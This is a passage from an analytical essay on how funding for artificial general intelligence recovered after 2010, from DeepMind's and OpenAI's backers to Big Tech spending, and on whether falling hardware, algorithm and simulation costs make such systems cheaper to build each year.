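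Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reported that venture capitalists said much the same at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague. The panellists agreed that they wanted their investments to make a profit within five to ten years. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said that investors fund something only when the end is in sight, and that in AI it was very far off. Tak Lo, of the Asian start-up programme Zeroth.ai, liked general AI intellectually but less as an investment. He preferred companies with a good business model or valuable data. Another panellist thought the wait was too uncertain even for Google and IBM.

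The panellists objected to the length of the wait, and nobody quoted in the article blamed the broken promises of earlier decades. New investors with no memory of the 1980s would also have objected to the wait, so Loosemore and Goertzel's expectation that distrust would fade addressed only part of the problem. Gazdik also thought that investors behave "like sheep" and wait for someone else to make the first big move. This would prolong a winter but make the recovery sudden once a few large investors had moved.

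The panel wanted governments to fund AGI first, since governments do not have to repay investors on a schedule. Some panelists suggested that private managers like themselves should handle the public money, which the reporter treated with suspicion. By 2018, however, people and companies that could wait for a return had already begun to put private money into AGI projects.

### DeepMind's first investors

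Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They openly aimed to build AGI. They found little funding in London beyond a few wealthy individuals, according to Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. One of those individuals, David Gammon, would invest only if his wife and three sons agreed. According to Blockworks' newsletter *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which also draws on Mallaby, the founders pitched the company to the family, including a son in middle school, and the family voted unanimously to invest.

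Most of the first money came from Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor who had backed Facebook early. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. When he got the chance in August 2010, he talked to Thiel about chess. His prepared remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight interested Thiel enough for him to meet the founders the next day.

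Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel's contribution matches the figures of about $2.25 million in Business Insider, which cites the New York Times, and $2.3 million in Mallaby's book. In return, Thiel's firm Founders Fund got nearly half of the company. Mallaby says DeepMind gave up so much because "there was no other capital available".

Thiel already believed that AGI was possible, so he did not need the Sputnik moment that Goertzel was hoping for. In 2009 he had said that his greatest fear about the Singularity was that it would take too long to arrive. He also liked investments that other people thought foolish. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, says that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian. This suggests a weakness in the loop, since most investors' scepticism may make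 a neglected technology more attractive to a contrarian.

### What AlexNet changed

The next step came from researchers working on image recognition, who did not need to persuade anyone that AGI was feasible. Geoffrey Hinton had kept working on neural networks at the University of Toronto while they were out of fashion. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which draws on public and private money, funded a small network of researchers that he led. In 2009 he took two graduate students to Microsoft for a summer project on speech. Within months they had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

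In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories. Given five guesses for each new picture, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up missed it 26.2% of the time. Some of the losing programs used specialised methods that their designers had refined for years.

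The main equipment for one of the most influential results in AI cost about $1,000. According to the team's paper, training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. The $1,000 excludes the researchers' salaries, years of earlier work on neural networks, and the labour of collecting and labelling the photographs. Still, the cards are a good example of what Loosemore and Goertzel meant by progress in allied fields, because gamers had paid for their development.

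Investors could see why AlexNet mattered without thinking about general intelligence. Technology companies had billions of photographs to sort and advertisements to place, and the same method was already working for speech. Neural networks also won competitions to recognise traffic signs and to screen molecules for possible drugs. Haigh says these results "ushered in a new investment frenzy around machine learning". People mostly sold the technology as "machine learning" or "deep learning", still avoiding the term "artificial intelligence".

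The price of researchers rose at once. In December 2012 Hinton and his two students auctioned their company, which had no product and no other staff. Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid, but Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021). That was nearly twice what Goertzel had wanted for five years of work by 33 people.

### Why Google bought DeepMind

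DeepMind was growing more expensive to run. By 2013 it was teaching programs to play old Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders, giving them only the picture on the screen and the score. This was a sensible way to study learning, and it also appealed to investors who had played the games as children. Hassabis used the Atari work to raise another $65 million. When the round was almost complete, Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million. He found a replacement at the last moment, but the company nearly missed payroll.

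According to the LessWrong review, by late 2012 Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre objection for that date. It makes more sense if Thiel was thinking of machine learning generally, since AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition that autumn and large companies were bidding for the people who made it. DeepMind had nearly run out of money even though interest in its methods was rising quickly.

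Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Both accounts could be right, because the danger would have passed once the funding round closed. Either way, Hassabis was tired of fundraising. Alan Eustace, a Google executive, had written to him on behalf of Google co-founder Larry Page. Page told Hassabis he could spend his career trying to build another Google or use the existing one to pursue AGI. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, may have helped by boasting about it to Page.

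Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, or $650 million in Mallaby's account. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made an offer. According to the LessWrong review, Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

The sale showed how an investor could profit from AGI without waiting for it. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000% in little more than three years. Company filings cited in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* show that Founders Fund still held about 27% of the shares, more than the three founders combined. The venture capitalists in Prague had measured the wait from investment to a finished AGI, but a fund only needs someone to buy its shares at a higher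 price. The buyer then needs its own reason to wait, or the price will eventually collapse.

Google had good reasons to wait. Page had a long-standing interest in AI, and advertising brought in far more money than DeepMind could spend. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, more than a hundred times what Thiel had invested. It billed other parts of Google's parent company £54 million for its services and lost £282 million overall. Hodson called the loss a pittance for such a rich company. But the company's chief financial officer had put Google Fiber, another long-term venture, on hold because it would take decades to pay off, so Page's sympathy probably helped to protect DeepMind.

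By then other companies were also spending heavily. According to The Economist's *Google leads in the race to dominate artificial intelligence* (2017), they completed $21.3 billion of AI-related mergers and acquisitions in roughly the first eleven months of 2017, about 26 times as much as in 2015. That implies only about $0.8 billion in 2015, three years after AlexNet. Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems for cars, cost about $15 billion and may account for most of the 2017 total. If so, the jump is better evidence of the market for a narrow product than of belief in AGI.

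Government money returned too. In 2018 DARPA announced a $2 billion campaign that included research on common sense, as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA announces $2B campaign to develop next wave of AI technologies* reported. One part of the campaign gave researchers 18 months to find out whether a new idea was feasible, which is a short time for anyone trying to build general intelligence.

### OpenAI's turn from donors to investors

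Google's purchase also alarmed some of its rivals. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, partly because they did not want Google to reach AGI first. Sutskever, one of the three people behind AlexNet, led its research. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed by Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who had recently attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. In 2010 an anonymous reader of Goertzel's blog had been glad that he lacked funding, because nobody knew how to make AGI safe, but by 2015 the fear that someone else would build AGI unsafely had become a reason to fund it.

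OpenAI announced that its backers, who included Musk, Hoffman and Thiel, had committed $1 billion. But in 2024, during a dispute with Musk, it said that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. This was still several times what Goertzel had asked for, but by 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for computing, and that donors would not provide that much.

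In 2019 OpenAI created a company under its non-profit's control that could take investors' money, and limited the first investors' return to 100 times their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and the two companies said they would work together on AGI. In a published description of its structure, OpenAI later advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Few companies give investors such a warning, and it suggests that at least some of the early money came from people who took the AGI mission seriously.

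Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. OpenAI agreed to run its programs on Microsoft's cloud, so some of the investment would come back as payments for computing. Microsoft gained the right to sell what OpenAI developed. A sceptic about AGI could have approved the deal for those reasons alone.

### ChatGPT and the spending that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that holds written conversations, in November 2022. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was about to release something similar. ChatGPT could draft letters, explain mathematics and write code, and anyone with a web browser could try it. It had tens of millions of users within weeks. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion.

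ChatGPT was much closer than the Atari games had been to the Sputnik Goertzel wanted, a demonstration that would convince funders who could not judge a technical design. It let them test a fairly general system on problems of their own choosing. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime". Google and its competitors responded by building more data centres.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and, as of their first-quarter earnings, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported, so the combined total is probably higher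 now. In 2010, Goertzel guessed that Kurzweil's readers would start worrying about AGI in about 2025, which turned out to be close.

Private investors have been equally willing. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

These totals overstate how much money goes to AGI. The four companies also buy warehouses, delivery vehicles and servers for ordinary websites, and they may use a data centre built for AI to answer customers' questions or choose advertisements. But even a small share of the totals would far exceed anything available in 2011. One per cent of the 2026 plan is $7.25 billion, or 290 times what Goertzel wanted for his five-year project.

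### Did the boom come for the reasons Loosemore and Goertzel gave?

Loosemore and Goertzel were too cautious about the size of the coming boom when they compared it to the internet boom. American venture capital funds invested about $100 billion in companies of all kinds in 2000, the peak year, and American telephone and cable companies spent a similar amount on their networks. Together that is perhaps $400 billion in today's money, well below what four companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is loose because it sets American spending on a whole boom against the worldwide spending of a few firms, but the AI boom is clearly at least as large.

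Their reasons are harder to assess because they gave almost none. If they meant that investors would fund AGI once convinced it was feasible, the history of DeepMind and OpenAI partly supports them. Thiel invested in DeepMind when it had no product and its founders openly wanted to build AGI. Google then bought it for hundreds of millions of dollars and tolerated large losses for years. OpenAI's donors could not expect any financial return.

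The other possibility is that investors paid for useful narrow products, which gradually became general. This explanation fits most of the investment better. AlexNet was an image classifier, and companies bought the technology behind it to recognise speech and pictures. In 2018, six years into the machine-learning boom, venture capitalists were still telling AGI researchers that they funded only applications. The largest spending came after ChatGPT showed there was a mass market for a conversational program. The companies that could afford it had earned their money from advertising, shopping and software. Even DeepMind had a rough plan to pay for its research by designing games, according to Hodson, though Blockworks says that Hassabis had no product in mind.

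People who believed in AGI supplied small amounts of money early, when there was nothing to sell, and kept a few teams working towards general systems. Customers for narrow AI supplied much more money, along with most of the hardware and much of the method. Thiel's first investment and all the donations to OpenAI total less than $140 million. The four technology companies planned to spend more than that every two hours in 2026. But without the early money, the large companies might have kept using neural networks to sort photographs for some years before anyone tried to make the networks general.

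This also means the boom did less for AGI's early stages than Loosemore and Goertzel's argument suggests. By the time the very large sums arrived, the public could already use a working system, much as with the internet. The hard period for AGI was roughly from 2010 to 2019, when a few patrons and the profits of one search company paid for much of the work.

### How much depended on a few people

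The recovery of the AGI laboratories can look like a chain of accidents. DeepMind might have struggled to get started if Thiel had not cared for chess, and Google might not have bought it if Musk had not boasted to Page. Without that purchase, Musk and Altman might not have founded OpenAI. Blockworks says it is only a slight exaggeration to credit investor relations with shaping "the future of…everything".

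Mallaby's claim that no other capital was available in 2010 is based only on DeepMind's history, and it is true only of investors willing to offer terms the founders could accept. Gammon did invest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, bought shares in two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Founders Fund's withdrawal in 2013 is a rough test of how much DeepMind depended on its main patron. DeepMind nearly ran out of cash, but another investor replaced Founders Fund, and within about a year Google, Facebook and Musk were all trying to buy the company.

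Hinton's group built AlexNet without any of these patrons, relying on university salaries, Canadian research grants and two graphics cards. After AlexNet's victory, companies would have looked for neural network researchers even if DeepMind had not existed, and Google bought Hinton's company more than a year before it bought DeepMind. Some of those researchers would probably have tried to build more general systems once they had large computers, since Sutskever and several others wanted to anyway.

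A few people therefore strongly influenced when the money came back and who received it. If they had refused, the field might have lost several years, and different companies would probably lead it today. It is much less likely that nobody would ever have funded it, because by 2013 at least four large companies in two countries were competing for people who could build neural networks, and each could have financed Goertzel's entire budget from a few days' revenue.

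## Does building such a system take less effort every year?

Loosemore and Goertzel's most useful argument against a permanent winter was that advances in allied fields, from computer hardware to neuroscience, keep making AGI easier to build. Their claim is about the effort requirement, meaning the money, labour and computing needed to build a given system at a given date. In the fifteen years since, better hardware and algorithms have reduced this requirement enormously, simulation has helped mainly with robots, and neuroscience has barely helped.

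### Cheaper chips and better tools

Hardware progress is usually measured by how many calculations per second a chip can do for each dollar of its price. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that this figure grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much computing every 1.7 years. The estimate weights each chip by how much customers spent on it, so it mainly reflects Nvidia's more expensive products. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the graphics chips typically used in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top chips of the day.

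None of these rates covers the whole period since 2011. If the slowest had held throughout, a dollar would now buy about 34 times as much computing as it did then. At the fastest rate, it would buy about 450 times as much. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts theoretical peak speed at a standard precision, but AI developers usually train with less precise arithmetic, which is faster. The chart includes the purchase price but not electricity, cooling or buildings.

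In 2010, free computers would have cut Goertzel's proposed budget by less than 15%, because salaries for his 33 people came to about $4.3 million of the $5 million a year he wanted. Falling chip prices became important because neural networks use computing to do work that programmers would otherwise do by hand. After 2012, when two gaming cards were enough to train AlexNet, researchers had a method that benefited directly from every fall in the price of computing.

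Progress in programming languages and computer science also saved labour. Alex Krizhevsky had to write his own software to run AlexNet on graphics cards. Free libraries such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch now handle most of that programming, including the calculus used to correct a network's errors. AI systems can also write much of the code, though they do not yet replace the programmer. In a November 2026 test listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

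### What an efficiency gain is

Better chips make each calculation cheaper, while better algorithms and training data reduce the number of calculations a developer needs. An efficiency gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the computing needed to train a system to the same level of capability. If the old method took 1,000 hours on some machine and the new one takes 100, the gain is ten. A developer can train the same system in 100 hours, or use the full 1,000 hours to train a better one that would have taken 10,000 hours with the old method. Researchers call this larger figure "effective compute", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

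Such gains began before the current boom. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It also cites Katja Grace's 2013 comparison of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, where better algorithms had contributed between roughly half as much as better hardware and the same amount. Grace suggested treating these estimates as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

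Most recent estimates concern language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text and underlie programs like ChatGPT. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about three each year. Their estimate covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

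*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The paper combines the results of 38 tests on 179 models into one capability score for each model. It then assumes that C = k ln F + b, where C is the capability score and F is the number of calculations used in training. The number k describes how much a model gains from extra computing alone, and b describes the quality of its algorithms and data.

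Comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average of 0.168 for k, the capability gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing. Among the most capable models of each date, b, the part of capability that doesn't depend on the amount of computing, rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the computing needed the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

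The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Using only Meta's Llama 2 family gives fourfold progress a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest of the prominent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it tracks the least computing any model has used to reach that level and measures how fast that record falls. By this measure, the computing required falls by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across levels, and 16 at the median, which means it halves every two to three months.

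### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate leaves out everything developers do to a model after pre-training, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering, which has become a large source of improvement. MIRI's figure includes that work. It also measures how quickly others catch up with a result, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Followers know that the result is possible and may know how the leader did it. They can also train a smaller model on the leading model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model for about 3% of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the original.

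Readers of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version on the forum LessWrong, raised several objections. One suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers were widely believed to have used huge amounts of computing inefficiently, making it easy for later models to match them with less. Repeating the analysis without them gave 44 times a year instead of 60, with the median still at 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. Other objections remain. Developers may tune newer models to do well on tests, or accidentally train them on the answers. Reasoning models also shift some of the computing from training to use, where this method does not count it.

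The rates for individual levels of capability range from a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year, so the averages are unreliable. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

A deeper problem, which affects even the lower estimates, is that some improvements bring larger gains in larger systems. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small amount of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much training. Extending the trend to the scale of recent models gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates about a millionfold beyond the LSTM experiments. If this is right, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from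 rising budgets, which increase the benefit of a few old ideas.

An Epoch AI review of studies found estimates that AI models become anywhere from 1.1 to 300 times as efficient each year. The review's best guess was about 10 times, with a range from 2 to 50. Even tenfold is hard to reconcile with the models themselves, according to the review. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released nearly six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better training data may explain much of the gap. Companies now filter their text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data.

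All these estimates show that the effort needed to reach a known result has been falling, except at the very bottom of their ranges. They differ on whether it falls by half or by nine-tenths each year.

### Training GPT-2 for $73

Training a language model as capable as GPT-2 has become much cheaper since OpenAI built the original in 2019. GPT-2 was trained to continue a passage of text, and it was one of the first programs to do so at length with reasonable fluency. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later estimated that the training took 32 of Google's AI machines 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 he reported that he could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 language tests in about three hours, on a computer with eight Nvidia H100 chips that he rented for about $73.

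The cost had therefore fallen by a factor of about 590 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. At the doubling times Epoch AI gives, cheaper hardware would account for a factor of between 5 and 17 over those years. Better algorithms, data and software would have to account for the remaining factor of between 34 and 114, or about 1.7 to 2 per year. This split is rough because Karpathy compared rental prices, while Epoch AI's figures come from purchase prices.

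Even a factor of 2 a year is below the central estimates for language models in general. One likely reason is that GPT-2 is small by current standards, so improvements that mainly help large systems would do little for it.

The $73 also leaves out most of what made the result possible. It covers one successful run, not Karpathy's time or the many experiments he and other enthusiasts had done to find the best settings. His training text came from a public collection filtered with the help of Llama 3, a model that cost Meta far more to train than GPT-2 had cost OpenAI. He also already knew that a network of about this size could reach the score he wanted, whereas OpenAI had to build GPT-2 to find out whether a larger model would be worth the money.

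### Practice in simulated worlds

Goertzel had hoped to teach OpenCog in a simulated preschool, and simulation has since become a standard way to train robots. A robot that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts. Real attempts happen one at a time, wear out the robot, and often need a person to reset the scene. In 2022 Google described a robot that learned from 130,000 demonstrations that its staff collected with 13 robots over 17 months. In a simulator, thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once, faster than real time, and a fall does no damage.

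Training a robot to walk takes much less effort than it used to. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Rudin and colleagues used one graphics card to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The skill then worked on the real robot. By late 2025, Seo and colleagues could train a humanoid robot to walk in 15 minutes on a single gaming card. Some advertised speeds deserve more caution. The makers of Genesis, a simulator released in December 2024, claimed it could run a robot arm 430,000 times faster than real time. Stone Tao, who works on a competing simulator, pointed out that the arm in that test was hardly moving, and found Genesis slower than existing tools on more typical tasks.

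Skills that depend on delicate contact don't transfer as well, because a simulator never gets friction, soft materials or faulty sensors exactly right. Trainers compensate by randomly varying the simulated physics, so that the program can handle the real world as one more variation. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on cubes of ordinary difficulty and 20% on the hardest. Simulators can now represent the sand and Play-Doh that had stopped Goertzel, but much more slowly than they simulate rigid objects.

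A newer approach replaces hand-written physics with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts from video what will happen next, in some cases taking account of an action. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from robots. With it, a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory picked up and moved new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, though it took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

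Minecraft, on which Goertzel based his world of blocks, has become a test for these systems. In 2025 a program called Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game entirely by practising inside its own world model, which it built from recordings of people playing. The task takes more than 20,000 actions in sequence, and the program succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

A poorly funded project can use a learned simulator if a richer project gives one away, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2. Building one from scratch is expensive because it means training another large network, which offsets part of the savings from running fewer real trials. Robots have also become cheaper. Willow Garage sold its PR2 research robot for $400,000 in 2010, while the Chinese company Unitree offered a humanoid for $16,000 in 2024.

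These advances did little for the most general systems built so far. Language models learned mainly from text that people had written for other reasons, not by exploring a simulated world. Practice environments such as simulated offices, websites and programming tasks have only recently become important to them. Epoch AI includes these environments in the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data.

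### Maps of the brain

Neuroscience could make AGI cheaper in two ways. It could reveal principles that designers can borrow, or it could produce a map of a brain complete enough for a computer to run a copy, an approach called brain emulation. The makers of a copy would not need to understand intelligence first.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In October 2024 a collaboration published a map of the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 another collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. That volume is roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and the project cost about $100 million.

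Emulation is much less advanced. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986 and still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer. In 2024 Philip Shiu and others built a working model of the fly's brain by adding simple electrical rules to the map, and it correctly predicted the responses of many neurons to tastes and touches. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used one of the world's fastest supercomputers to simulate a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model like Shiu's to a simulated fly's body, but neither this simulation nor the mouse one can do useful work.

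The American intelligence agencies' research arm paid for the mouse map through Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, a programme meant to find ideas for improving machine learning. So far, machine learning has mostly helped brain mapping instead, with neural networks tracing the neurons in the microscope images, a job that would have taken people far too long. Brain maps produced neither the Transformer nor the better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which together account for most of the efficiency gains in Epoch AI's breakdown.

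Studies of the visual cortex in the 1950s and 1960s helped shape the design of image-recognition networks, including AlexNet. Cognitive psychology also made its main contribution before 2011, through David Rumelhart, a psychologist who helped show how to train networks with several layers. It is hard to find a reduction in the cost of AI since 2011 that began in either brain research or cognitive psychology.

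### Cheaper answers, more expensive records

The best price data on AI are for using finished systems, not building them, but we can still use them to test Loosemore and Goertzel's idea that the same result keeps getting cheaper. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 in about two years. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the yearly drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

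Prices per token can mislead, because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year on science, mathematics and programming tests, though there were too few programming results to rule out no change in price on that test. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. To estimate how much better algorithms contributed, the paper looks at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profits low, and removes the effect of falling chip prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

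Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range from 10% to 59%. That is much slower than a threefold to tenfold annual fall, which is 67% to 90%. The two studies differ partly because Zhu averaged over hundreds of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest route to each score. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only about 37% to 57% a year. The periods also differ, and Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026.

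Companies hardly ever cut the price of a model already on sale. Half of the decline in prices came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Someone had to develop those models, so the price of a fixed capability does not fall merely because time passes. Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen, because the available data recorded each model's token use only once, and withdrew an earlier finding that this price had fallen.

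Meanwhile, the cost of the most capable system of the day has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their tests cost 3 to 18 times more each year. The most recent models do better the longer they reason, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out about OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their makers can therefore get a higher score by paying for more computing. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at full effort on a set of visual puzzles. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, a new record costs ten times more than the last. About half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending, but the share was small on mathematics and programming.

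The cost of building the leading systems has risen as well. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending also covers research and serving customers, so it is not the cost of any single model.

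None of this directly contradicts Loosemore and Goertzel. They said that a given system gets cheaper to build, whereas the frontier cost is for a different and better system each year. It also reflects what rich companies choose to spend to be first, which may be more than they need to. But nobody has built AGI yet, so the first one would be a new frontier system, and in recent years each of those has tended to cost more than the one before.

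### What this leaves for a poor project

Suppose a small group tries to build the first AGI on the same modest budget every year. It benefits fully from cheaper chips and free software, and it can repeat last decade's achievements for the price of a meal. These are real advantages over Goertzel's position in 2010. In a permanent winter, though, the group would have nobody ahead of it to copy. The rates of 16 to 60 times a year measure how quickly it gets cheaper to match an existing model, often by learning from its output, not how quickly it gets cheaper to build the first one.

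Measuring an efficiency gain requires comparing two methods of reaching the same result. No method of building AGI is known, so nobody can say whether it would cost $1 billion or $100 trillion today, or whether any amount of money would be enough with current ideas. If Goertzel's design was sound, falling costs would eventually have made his project affordable. Falling costs let a group without a design run more experiments for the same money, but it does not know how many it needs.

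Small experiments may also mislead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and concludes that some advances show their value only when developers use a lot of computing. A poor group could try the right idea, see little benefit, and drop it. This is a serious handicap, but small experiments can still reveal some advances. The Transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of six even in very small tests, and AlexNet's makers found their breakthrough on equipment a student could afford.

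Falling costs also give sponsors a reason to wait. If the same money will buy twice as much computing in two years, a long project that starts now may finish after a shorter one that starts later. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* models this problem, and the simplest version of the model implies that no one should spend more than 42.6 months training a single system. Better algorithms strengthen the case for delay. A sponsor who fully accepted Loosemore and Goertzel's argument about allied fields could therefore decide to keep the money for now. Such delays could lengthen a winter, but they would not make it permanent, because waiting stops being worthwhile once the project is cheap enough to finish quickly.

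Labour is the requirement least likely to shrink on its own. Free software lets one programmer do what once took several, but someone still has to think of the design, and people who can do that are expensive during a boom, as the auction of Hinton's company showed. They would cost much less in a funding winter, when a patient group could hire them for an ordinary academic salary, as the University of Toronto had done with Hinton.

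## Would costs keep falling if money for AI dried up?

Loosemore and Goertzel's reply about allied fields works only if those fields don't depend on AI companies for money. If they do, a collapse in AI spending would also slow the progress that is supposed to make AGI affordable. This was hardly a concern in 2011, but AI companies have since become the chip industry's most important customers.

### Who paid in 2011

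In 2011 people bought several hundred million personal computers and several hundred million smartphones, and their money paid for faster processors and memory. Nvidia sold most of its chips to gamers and designers. Since 2007 it had let scientists program its graphics cards for general calculations, but AI researchers were a small part of that market.

The web also supplied training data as a by-product of other activity. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* explains that GPT-2 was trained on text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up as worth reading.

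This arrangement had already survived one AI winter. Chips kept improving through the slump that began in the late 1980s because offices and households wanted better computers, which is partly why an ordinary PC could transcribe speech by the end of the 1990s. Neuroscience and cognitive psychology also had their own sponsors, mainly governments and medical charities. Those two fields would probably lose the least in an AI crash today, although they have contributed less than other fields to making AI cheaper.

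### What AI pays for now

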